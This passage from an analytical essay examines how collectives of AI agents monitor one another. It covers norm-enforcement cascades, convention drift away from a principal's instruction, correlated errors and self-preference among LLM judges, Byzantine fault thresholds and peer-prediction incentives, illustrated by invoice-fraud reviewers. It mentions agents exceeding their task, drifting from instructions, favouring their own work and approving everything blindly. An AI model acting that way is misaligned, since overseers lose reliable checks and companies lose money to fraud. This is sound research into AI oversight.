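Competition between groups has the same limit. Groups with wasteful rules may shrink or copy more successful groups, so harmful rules can disappear even though no single member could safely break them. But competition favours rules that help a group survive against its rivals, as the lysine cartel's rule did. A company that runs only one collective also has nothing to compare it with.

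Whether AI agents bear the consequences depends on how people build and reward them. In July, the damage fell on Hugging Face and OpenAI. In the invoice office, if a payment goes to a fraudster, the company loses £8,200. Agents 4 and 7 lose no money and move on to the next invoice without having to explain the loss to a supplier.

The company could try to give the agents a stake by rewarding them for correct payments. Someone must then find out which payments were correct, and if that person is independent of the agents, the company has introduced an outside check. If the reward depends instead on approval from other agents, an agent is penalised for displeasing its reviewers. This is the penalty of 3.8 from the earlier example, and it works equally well for any rule the reviewers favour.

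### Rules that almost nobody believes in

A group may enforce a rule that most of its members privately dislike. In Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, people praise clothes they cannot see because they fear looking stupid. Fear explains why they go along with the pretence, but it is harder to see why they would pressure others to go along too. The sociologist Michael Macy notes that game theory can show why a group stays in this situation but not how it gets there.

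Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, proposed that people enforce the rule to look sincere. Someone who only complies may seem to want approval, whereas someone who criticises others for not complying looks like a true believer. They built a computer simulation to see what would happen if people behaved this way.

The simulation had 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. The agents were simple programs following fixed rules, not language models. A few were true believers, who always complied. The rest were disbelievers, each with a conviction between 0 and 0.38 that measured how strongly it resisted pressure. The pressure on an agent was the share of its neighbours enforcing the rule minus the share pressing others to break it. A disbeliever complied if the pressure exceeded its conviction. It also began to enforce the rule if the pressure exceeded its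 conviction by more than 0.125, the assumed burden of enforcing it.

If a disbeliever has eight neighbours and three of them are true believers who enforce the rule, the pressure on it is 3/8, or 0.375. The disbeliever will then enforce the rule itself if its conviction is below 0.25. About two-thirds of disbelievers fall below that level. Each one that starts enforcing adds to the pressure on its neighbours, some of whom then start too. Eventually almost everyone complies, and the true believers can stop enforcing because the disbelievers are doing it for them.

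Five believers among 995 disbelievers could start this process if they were close together, but not if they were scattered at random or if every agent could see the whole population. When every agent can see all 999 others, five enforcers produce a pressure of only about 0.005, which is too little to recruit anyone. Adding an equal number of disbelievers who could never be persuaded did not prevent the cascade. When the researchers made the agents' decisions partly random, the cascade could start with no true believers.

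Contact with distant parts of the population helped prevent cascades. The researchers replaced some links between neighbours with links to agents chosen at random. Cascades became smaller and rarer when they replaced more than about 1% of the links, and stopped when they replaced more than 10%. Each agent then came under pressure from fewer neighbours in a local cluster, and had a more accurate picture of how unpopular the rule was. For AI agents, this is an argument for drawing reviewers at random from the whole group instead of letting the same few agents review one another. But random selection only makes it harder for mutual enforcement to start. If everyone is already enforcing the rule, an agent that can see the whole group has even more reason to comply.

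In another version, agents that had enforced the rule for long enough began to believe in it, and the rule then collapsed. The converts no longer had any insincerity to hide, so they stopped pressuring others. In the run the researchers describe, every agent except the original believers was enforcing the rule by step 80, but two-thirds were refusing to comply by step 600.

People might not behave as the simulation assumes, so Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested its central assumption on students. Each of 52 students tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine, supposedly alongside five other tasters, whose answers came from a computer. All three samples came from the same bottle, but one had vinegar added. Before the student answered, four of the simulated tasters gave high marks to one of the samples without vinegar and very low marks to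 the other. The fifth answered after the student and rated those two samples equally.

About 53% of the students whose results weren't lost in a computer crash agreed that the second sample was worse. Everyone then graded the tasters' ability, either in public or in private. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter below the majority in public, but above the majority in private. If the majority had convinced them, their private grades should have favoured the majority too.

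In a second experiment, 76 students rated a passage of deliberate nonsense by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to an invented Harvard professor. On a scale from 0 to 4, students gave the passage an average of 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing others praise it. Again, those who joined in the praise marked down a dissenter more when the grades they gave were public. In a third study, observers thought people who enforced a rule were more sincere in supporting it.

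People do not always go along with a false judgement. In a small pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the wine that contained vinegar, and the students disagreed. Willer and colleagues suggest that mild pressure sways people only when they have some doubt about the right answer. Observers are not always fooled either. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) point to cases in which audiences readily suspected that an enforcer had something to hide, and study when such suspicions arise.

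These experiments involved people, and a language model may have no comparable worry about looking insincere. It could still produce the same pattern if its training rewarded agreeing with reviewers. Unlike Willer and colleagues, investigators could then compare an agent's messages to the group with its written reasoning. The July agents admitted in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. This is not evidence of false enforcement, because most of them were not punishing dissenters. It does show that a group's public messages can be a poor guide to what its members think of the rule they are following, and that someone has to read the transcripts to find out.

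### How a new convention takes hold

The rule itself can also change, and groups of language models can settle on a new one very quickly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five turns, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

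Every group nevertheless settled on a single letter. Three of the four language models tested did so within about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. This is how a harmless convention should form, since no letter is better than another and the agents only need to choose the same one.

Groups of agents can favour one letter even when single agents show no preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, the researchers asked single agents running Llama 3.1 to choose 10,000 times without any history. The agents chose M 5,079 times, which is consistent with no preference, but all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. The preference came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. An agent that had first played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters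 swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated over repeated meetings until the whole group used the same letter.

A developer could test an agent on its own 10,000 times, find no bias, and still be unable to predict which rule a group of identical copies would adopt.

The researchers then started groups in complete agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. They looked for the smallest number of these committed agents that could make the whole group switch. The table shows separate results for M, the letter that the model's groups tended to favour, and Q, the less favoured letter.

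| Language model | Group size | Committed agents needed to displace M | Committed agents needed to displace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The 2% figure is one agent in a group of 48, and it comes from only three runs, with agents that remembered three turns instead of five. One of the other groups needed two-thirds of its agents to overturn a rule, so 2% is not a general threshold. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

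The zero in the table may matter more for drift, because it means that groups running Llama 3.1 left Q for M without any committed agents. If a principal had told such a group to use Q, the group would have abandoned the instruction without an attacker, a dispute or a member trying to change it. A principal may happen to pick a rule that a group of its agents tends to leave.

Choosing between letters is very different from making a choice about fraud, because the game rewarded only agreement and the agents had no outside instruction to prefer either letter. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the thresholds may not apply to current ones. Some critics also argued that the agents may have been repeating patterns from similar games in their training data. Ashery and colleagues had tried to reduce this risk by replacing the letters with random strings and rewriting the instructions, and the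 groups still developed preferences. *Reply to "Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage"* (2025) accepts that more work is needed. The objection matters less to a principal than to a scientist, because the group has drifted even if it did so by imitating its training data.

Drift becomes harder to reverse when members also punish one another. Suppose the invoice agents have come to accept new account numbers whenever the covering e-mail looks genuine. Agent 2 still follows the company's original instruction and blocks such payments. The other nine now think agent 2 is breaking the rule by holding up good invoices, so they mark it down, using the same penalties that once enforced the company's instruction.

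### Does isolation make drift inevitable?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a society of AI agents that keeps learning from its own activity in complete isolation cannot stay as safe as it was at the start. If this is right, a self-monitoring collective that learns from itself will lose its standard, however good its members are at first.

Their argument treats the standard as a probability distribution, written π\*, over everything an agent might write. Acceptable outputs have nearly all the probability. The agents' actual behaviour in round *t* is another distribution, *P*ₜ. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up, over all possible outputs *z*,

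π\*(*z*) × log[π\*(*z*) / *P*ₜ(*z*)].

The sum is zero when the two distributions match, and grows when agents rarely produce outputs the standard calls for. Suppose the standard gives acceptable outputs a probability of 99%. The divergence is at least 0.07 if the agents produce acceptable outputs 90% of the time, and at least 0.46 if they do so 60% of the time.

In each round, the agents generate a sample of text, may filter it, and train on what is left. The filter can depend only on the agents' current state, so it could represent members judging one another's work, which makes the argument relevant to self-monitoring. Isolation means that no new information about π\* comes in after the start. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, then implies that the agents' state cannot gain information about π\*. The agents can preserve or lose what they know of the standard, but they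 cannot recover what they have lost.

Wang and colleagues explain that the loss could happen when an acceptable behaviour is so rare that it is missing from the sample. In the invoice office, this might be telephoning a supplier whose account number has changed twice in a month. If the behaviour makes up one in 1,000 outputs and the agents sample 1,000, the chance that it never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Their argument assumes that training tends to make the behaviour less likely when neither it nor anything similar appears in the sample. The behaviour is then more likely to be missing from the next sample, and may eventually disappear.

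A group could plausibly forget rare but important precautions this way, but this does not establish that safety must decline. The data processing inequality allows information to stay constant. The theorem about growing divergence applies only once some acceptable behaviour has become very rare, and it relies on the assumption about what training does to missing behaviour. The formal conclusion is therefore that isolated groups "typically" move towards worse behaviour, which is weaker than the summary's "impossible". The comparison with the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system tends to increase, is an analogy and adds nothing to the proof.

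Even agents that retain full information about the standard could ignore it. A group could also preserve its original knowledge of the standard without any fresh information, by keeping an unchanged copy of its original model and using that copy to filter each new sample. The mathematical model excludes this possibility because every agent in it retrains in every round.

For evidence, Wang and colleagues ran two small systems based on the language model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, an agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both learned from the results. In the other, agents talked and stored summaries of what they had learned. After each round, the researchers gave the agents 50 harmful requests, using prompts designed to get round their safety training. They also tested the agents on 817 questions that check for common falsehoods.

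Both systems became easier to attack and less truthful. In the question-and-answer system, the average harmfulness of responses to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The system that stored summaries resisted attacks better but lost truthfulness faster, perhaps because it based later summaries on earlier ones that contained errors.

These results fit the theory but do not test its main claim, that isolation causes the decline. The researchers describe no comparison run in which the same agents received outside corrections. A study they cite for their harmfulness scale found that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data looks harmless, so the same decline might have occurred without isolation. The agents also started at 3.6 out of 5, so they were already giving quite harmful answers under attack. The experiment covered twenty rounds with one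 small model, so it cannot show what happens to every isolated group.

The paper's examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are even weaker evidence. Agents there joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism, which Wang and colleagues treat as a shared false belief, though it could equally be a joke or a game. Another agent published what looked like a secret access key. Others joked about it, but they also warned against using the key and advised replacing it at once. Wang and colleagues classify this as a collusion attack, although the advice was sound. The researchers selected the examples, and the site was not an isolated society, because people could set up agents and tell them what to post.

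A better experiment would start three groups from the same model and give them the same amount of training. The first would be completely isolated, the second would receive a small share of independently checked examples, and the third would keep an unchanged copy of the original model as a filter. If only the first declined, isolation would be the likely cause. If the third performed as well as the second, a good stored copy might partly replace an outside check.

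Even then, preserving the standard would not guarantee that members applied it as the principal meant. The ten invoice agents could keep the company's instruction word for word and still pay the fraudster, because the instruction says to pay only into the bank account on file, and agent 4 can change which account is on file.

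## The verdict: what many judges add when they make the same mistakes

Agent 7 might accept agent 4's new number as "the account on file" and approve the £8,200 payment. The company could guard against this mistake by having nine agents review each payment and following the majority. This gives less protection if the other eight are likely to read the instruction the same way agent 7 did.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

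In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a jury's majority vote is more reliable than a single juror's. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. Jurors err independently when one juror's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. If each juror is right less than half the time, the reverse holds, and a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

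Suppose each of the nine reviewers judges 80% of invoices correctly. The majority is wrong only if at least five reviewers err on the same invoice. If they err independently, the majority is right on about 98% of invoices.

Now suppose that on 10% of invoices a common cause, such as the shared misreading of "on file", misleads all nine reviewers. On the other 90% they err independently, and each is right eight times in nine. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, because 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, so a company testing them one by one would notice no difference. But the majority is now wrong on every invoice in the first group and a few in the second.

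| Number of reviewers | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

Extra reviewers remove nearly all the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones, so the error rate cannot fall below 10%. Requiring a unanimous vote before paying would not catch the shared mistakes either, because all nine reviewers approve those payments. Someone who saw only the votes would be most confident about these cases. The July agents' false belief about scoring similarly looked better supported each time another agent repeated it.

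### How many judges a group is really worth

When reviewers give scores and the group takes the average, there is a simple way to measure what the overlap costs. Let *r* be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If each score has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* scores has a variance of σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The average of *m* independent scores has a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

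*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent reviewers. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a thousand reviewers count as fewer than two. In the common-cause example, *r* is about 0.44, so the nine reviewers count as about two.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it can mislead a company that wants to know how often a fraud gets past every judge. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more judges, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail at once.

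For example, suppose three reviewers each check the same 100 fraudulent invoices. Each reviewer misses 20, and any two of them miss 10 in common. In one office, every pair misses the same 10, so all three reviewers miss those 10. In another office, each pair misses a different 10, so all three never miss the same invoice. The correlation between any two reviewers is the same in both offices. But if a single rejection blocks a payment, the first office pays 10 of the fraudulent invoices and the second pays none. If the majority decides, the first still pays 10, while the second pays 30. To find out which kind of office it has, the company must count the frauds that reviewers missed together, which requires knowing which invoices were fraudulent.

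### What researchers have measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the early studies, covered more than 350 models. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On the first leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

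Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this. A company that upgrades all its reviewers should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but the reviewers may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

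These studies are only indirect evidence about an approval panel. Two reviewers who are both wrong about whether to approve a payment must have given the same wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong on the same invoice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

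The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority of judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes should have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under the same assumption.

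The effective number stayed low even without the more ambiguous sentence pairs, where a "wrong" answer may only be an unpopular one. It rose no higher than 2.67 when Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of people agreed. In a separate test, where judges picked the better of two responses and the right choice was fixed in advance, it was 1.99. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors on the sentence task slightly more correlated.

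Errors also overlap among newer models. In June 2026, Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The form of the question also affects how often every model fails. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model failed on 10 of them. A large group answering multiple-choice questions, or voting to approve or reject, will usually include someone who guesses correctly. But a single lucky rejection does not help a company that follows the majority.

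#### Majorities and the best single judge

A majority vote can even do worse than the group's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the majority missed an answer that at least one model had right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

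This is an argument for replacing the panel with its best member only if the collective can identify that member. The researchers could do so only because they had an answer key, which a self-monitoring collective lacks. If it picks its best reviewer by how much each one agrees with the others, it will tend to favour whoever shares the common mistakes.

#### Do reviewers from different model families help?

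The usual advice is to choose reviewers built by different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 models with publicly available weights. If two reviewers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

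The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest is due to correlation. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of frauds, with a correlation of 0.36. They both miss the same 4.2% of frauds. If the company replaces one with an equally good reviewer from another family, and the correlation falls to 0.26, both miss 3.3%. If it instead halves each reviewer's error rate and the correlation stays at 0.36, both miss 2.0%.

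Gorbett and colleagues found almost exactly this fall in correlation, from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs across families. They used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Kohli's results are consistent with this, since the three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families.

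A company can do somewhat better by choosing models by how differently they behave rather than by who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the text that 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts. They treated two models as alike if a compression program could store their responses in much less space together than apart. Groups of five models that differed most by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than random groups of similar ability. This reduction is useful, especially since the measure needs no answer key, but most of the wrong answers remain.

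Models fail together more often in some kinds of work than in others. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Buddhist texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had major errors in only one model's translation, and none had them in all four. Comparing the translations would therefore expose many errors. But the researchers judged only translations that an automatic measure had flagged as outliers. This left 322 of the 600 translations of these passages unjudged, so the researchers may have missed some shared errors.

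#### Finding shared errors from inside

A group can catch some of its shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. In the invoice office, reviewers could answer separately whether an account belongs to the supplier and whether it belongs to someone else.

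This check detects contradictions, so it misses errors that reviewers make consistently. If two agents both say the fraudster's account belongs to the supplier, and both deny that it belongs to anyone else, the check can't distinguish them from two agents that are right. Depending on the test, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. Training reviewers to be more consistent could make their errors harder to detect, because they would contradict themselves less often without necessarily being right more often.

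Giving reviewers reliable evidence works better. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested panels of three small models on true claims and on claims made false by changing a number or a name. In the two main sets of claims, the panels unanimously accepted false ones about 3 and 18 times as often as they would have if the judges' errors were independent. With trusted reference texts, the same judges never unanimously accepted a false claim. This is a best case, because the texts were trustworthy only because the researchers had chosen them. With references found by an ordinary search program, the judges still accepted fewer false claims than they did with no references, but they also rejected more true ones.

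### Judges that favour their own work

When the reviewer is a copy of the agent it reviews, the two are likely to miss mostly the same errors. Nearly all the July agents ran on one model. If a company uses copies of one model throughout its invoice office, agent 7 will be reviewing work much like its own.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

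Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is harder to measure because a good model may rate its answers highly when they deserve it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that early studies did not separate this from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the preference shown by stronger models was justified. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge had done the same task badly.

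More recent work still finds that models favour their own answers after allowing for quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with authorship hidden. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Because all eight models ranked the same text, its quality could not explain the difference. All eight placed their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average.

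This does not establish that the models that wrote the answers were wrong and the other seven right. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it considers good, and may then rank it highly for the same reasons. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using requirements that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or code passed a test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when the work was their own. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake for its own work as for that of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. A panel of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

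A plausible explanation is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code will misunderstand it again when checking that code. Self-preference would then be an extreme case of correlated error, and hiding the author's name would do little to reduce it. This fits the medical results, where the bias appeared even when the judges did not know who had written what, and was slightly smaller when they did.

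Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different result with a task that had no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose selections they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. The task removed differences in writing style and quality, so it probably also removed much of what produces self-preference in ordinary text. Hiding authorship is easy and can prevent the effect of labels, but a company that wants to reduce self-preference that comes from the text itself needs a reviewer that makes different mistakes from the author.

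### Byzantine faults and the limits of counting

Engineers who design computer networks often plan for Byzantine faults, in which a failed member may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different members. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if its working members still reach the same decision. Suppose *n* agents must agree on whether to pay or hold an invoice, up to *f* of them may fail in this way, and messages may take any length of time to arrive. Agreement is then possible only if *n* is greater than 3*f*.

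The number comes from how groups of voters overlap. Because *f* agents may never reply, the office must be able to act on *n* − *f* votes. Suppose one group of *n* − *f* agents votes "pay" and another votes "hold". The two groups share at least *n* − 2*f* agents, who voted both ways. A working agent never does that. If the overlap contains more than *f* agents, at least one of them is working, so the conflict cannot arise. This requires *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

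With three agents, one of which may be faulty, two sets of two votes may share only the faulty agent. That agent can tell one colleague to pay and the other to hold, and each will count a majority for its own decision. With four agents, any two sets of three votes share at least two agents, and at least one of those must be working. The ten invoice agents can tolerate three faults.

Zanolini (2026) explains in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that a lower threshold is enough for plain facts. If all the reviewers look at the same invoice and every working reviewer eventually gives the true answer, *n* only has to exceed 2*f*. The office waits for *f* + 1 matching votes, so at least one of them comes from a working reviewer.

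Both thresholds depend on *f*, which the company cannot learn from the votes. A reviewer that is honestly mistaken counts as a fault, as does one that lies. If all ten agents misread the instruction, there are ten faults, and the procedure for tolerating three will give the office a wrong decision that the agents agree on. So the company needs to know which agents can fail together as well as how many might fail.

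Suppose seven of the ten agents check the account number against the supplier file, and the other three check it against the original contract. Either record might be wrong, but not both. The seven vote to pay and the three vote to hold. This majority only reflects how many agents checked each record, so no voting rule can show which record is right. If four agents used the file, three used the contract and three telephoned the supplier, the office could safely follow any answer that two of the three sources supported. In Zanolini's tests on payment approval, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, and blocked far fewer correct payments.

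### Does discussion help?

So far, the reviewers have mostly voted separately. If they discussed the case first, a reviewer that had noticed the changed account number could tell the others. But discussion could also lead reviewers to give up correct judgements to fit in with the group.

Conformity can do harm even when every member behaves sensibly. Suppose the nine reviewers, each right 80% of the time and erring independently, announce their verdicts in turn, without giving reasons. Each gives its own reading the same weight as each earlier verdict that still carries information. If the first two agree, the third follows them even if its own reading differs, because it is outnumbered two to one. Later reviewers are in the same position and follow them too. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third decides as if it were first. The group ends up wrong about 6% of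 the time, three times as often as if everyone had voted separately, and it also tends to look more united than it would have with separate votes.

Studies of people have found that social influence can cause herding or improve estimates. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested discussion among language models in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. Each group had three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered separately, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to try to reach consensus. The four tasks were estimating the number of discs in a jar, rating scientific papers, spotting sabotage by an AI agent, and forecasting football matches.

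In all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate on average than the mean of the group's separate answers. For the jars, the average squared error on a logarithmic scale fell by about 16%. Letting the models see one another's estimates without discussing them also helped, but less. The sabotage task is the closest to mutual monitoring. The groups read 50 records of agents at work, half of which contained a hidden malicious goal, and rated how suspicious each one was. Discussion made the ratings more accurate in 19 of the 25 sabotage cases, and on average the groups did not flag any of the harmless records.

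Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing measurable from talking. The researchers tested this on the jars and the papers but not on sabotage, so it is only a reasonable guess that copies monitoring one another would gain nothing either. As with voting, the best model could do better alone than the mixed groups. Google's model did so on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's on the papers, but nobody could have known this in advance.

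The experiment also showed a possible sign of conformity. After the sabotage discussions, each model gave a new rating by itself and was free to choose any value. In 417 of 447 cases, it repeated the group's rating exactly. This was often a good choice, because the group's rating was usually better than the model's first one. But in some cases, a model that was right may have given way to two that were wrong. A direct test would start with groups in which only one member had the correct answer and count how often that member persuaded the others and how often it gave in.

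Discussion is most likely to help when members have noticed different things, make different mistakes and explain their reasons. Conformity is a greater danger when members see one another's conclusions but not the reasons for them, or when they value agreement for its own sake. If they all start with the same error, discussion is unlikely to correct it, because nobody is there to argue for the right answer.

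The company could therefore have each reviewer record a verdict before the discussion, and keep it with the final one. Nine approvals recorded after the discussion may provide little more evidence than one. The earlier verdicts would show how many reviewers had doubts and then dropped them, provided the reviewers recorded what they really thought.

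## The incentive to report: why members may approve everything

Whether reviewers record what they really think depends partly on what they gain by it. The company would like to reward agent 7 for correct verdicts, but without ground truth it can only compare agent 7's verdicts with another member's, so it might instead reward reviewers for agreeing with each other.

### Rewarding agreement

Suppose two reviewers judge every payment separately, and each earns 1 when their verdicts match. One payment in ten breaks the standard. A reviewer that examines a payment is right 90% of the time, independently of the other reviewer, but the effort reduces its payoff by 0.09. It can avoid this effort by giving the same answer every time.

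Two honest reviewers match when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). They therefore match on 82% of payments, and after subtracting the 0.09 spent on checking, each earns an average of 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73 per payment. If both approve everything, they always match and spend nothing, so each earns 1 per payment.

A reviewer does better by approving blindly, even when its partner is honest. The honest partner correctly approves 81% of all payments and mistakenly approves another 1% that are bad. The blind approver therefore matches it 82% of the time and saves the 0.09 that checking would take.

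| The reviewer's own approach | Partner is honest | Partner approves everything | Partner flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines and reports honestly | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Approves everything | **0.82** | **1** | 0 |
| Flags everything | 0.18 | 0 | **1** |

The bold figure in each column marks the best reply to that kind of partner. A pair is in a Nash equilibrium when neither member can gain by changing its approach alone. This is true when both members approve everything or both flag everything, but not when both report honestly.

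Examining a payment earns a reviewer nothing here because bad payments are rare. Out of 100 payments, the reviewer correctly flags 9 bad ones and wrongly flags 9 sound ones. So when it sees a fault, the fault is real only half the time, and its partner is as likely to approve the payment as to flag it. If only 2% of payments were bad, the partner would approve about 78% of the payments the reviewer found fault with, and a reviewer that wanted to match its partner would not report the faults it saw.

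Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, described the same problem in customer ratings. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If the site rewards her for agreeing with other buyers, she will not report what happened.

### Peer prediction

Their solution, called peer prediction, takes into account how common each verdict is. A program uses the reviewer's verdict to forecast its partner's verdict, then scores the forecast against the partner's actual verdict. For example, the program forecasts a 50% chance that the partner will flag a payment if agent 7 flags it, and an 11% chance if agent 7 approves it. The score comes from a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score when the forecast uses the true probabilities. One such rule takes the natural logarithm of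 the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

If agent 7 has found a fault and its partner is honest, flagging the payment scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, whatever the partner reports. Approving it scores ln 0.89 half the time and ln 0.11 the other half, for an average of −1.16. If agent 7 has found no fault, approving scores −0.35 on average and flagging scores −0.69. The honest verdict scores higher in both cases, and agent 7 does not have to work out any probabilities itself.

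The company can add a constant to make the scores positive, and multiply them to make up for the effort of examining payments. It would have to multiply them here, because examining payments raises agent 7's average score by about 0.085 over blind approval, just short of the 0.09 needed to offset the effort. The company might double the scores, which would make honesty a Nash equilibrium, as Miller and colleagues proved for this kind of method in general.

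But the proof assumes that the partner is honest. If both reviewers approve everything, the program forecasts an 89% chance of approval each time, and an approval always follows. Each reviewer then scores −0.12 without examining anything, which is better than the −0.41 that honest reviewers score even before accounting for their effort. This is called an uninformative equilibrium, because no one can tell from the reports what the reviewers saw or whether they looked.

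Later methods try to remove the reward for this kind of agreement. One rewards a match, then subtracts the rate at which the two reviewers would match by chance, given how often each approves. If both approve everything, they always match, but they would also always match by chance, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Honest reviewers match 82% of the time and would match by chance 70.5% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). Subtracting the effort of reviewing leaves each with about 0.025, so honest reviewing now earns more than approving everything.

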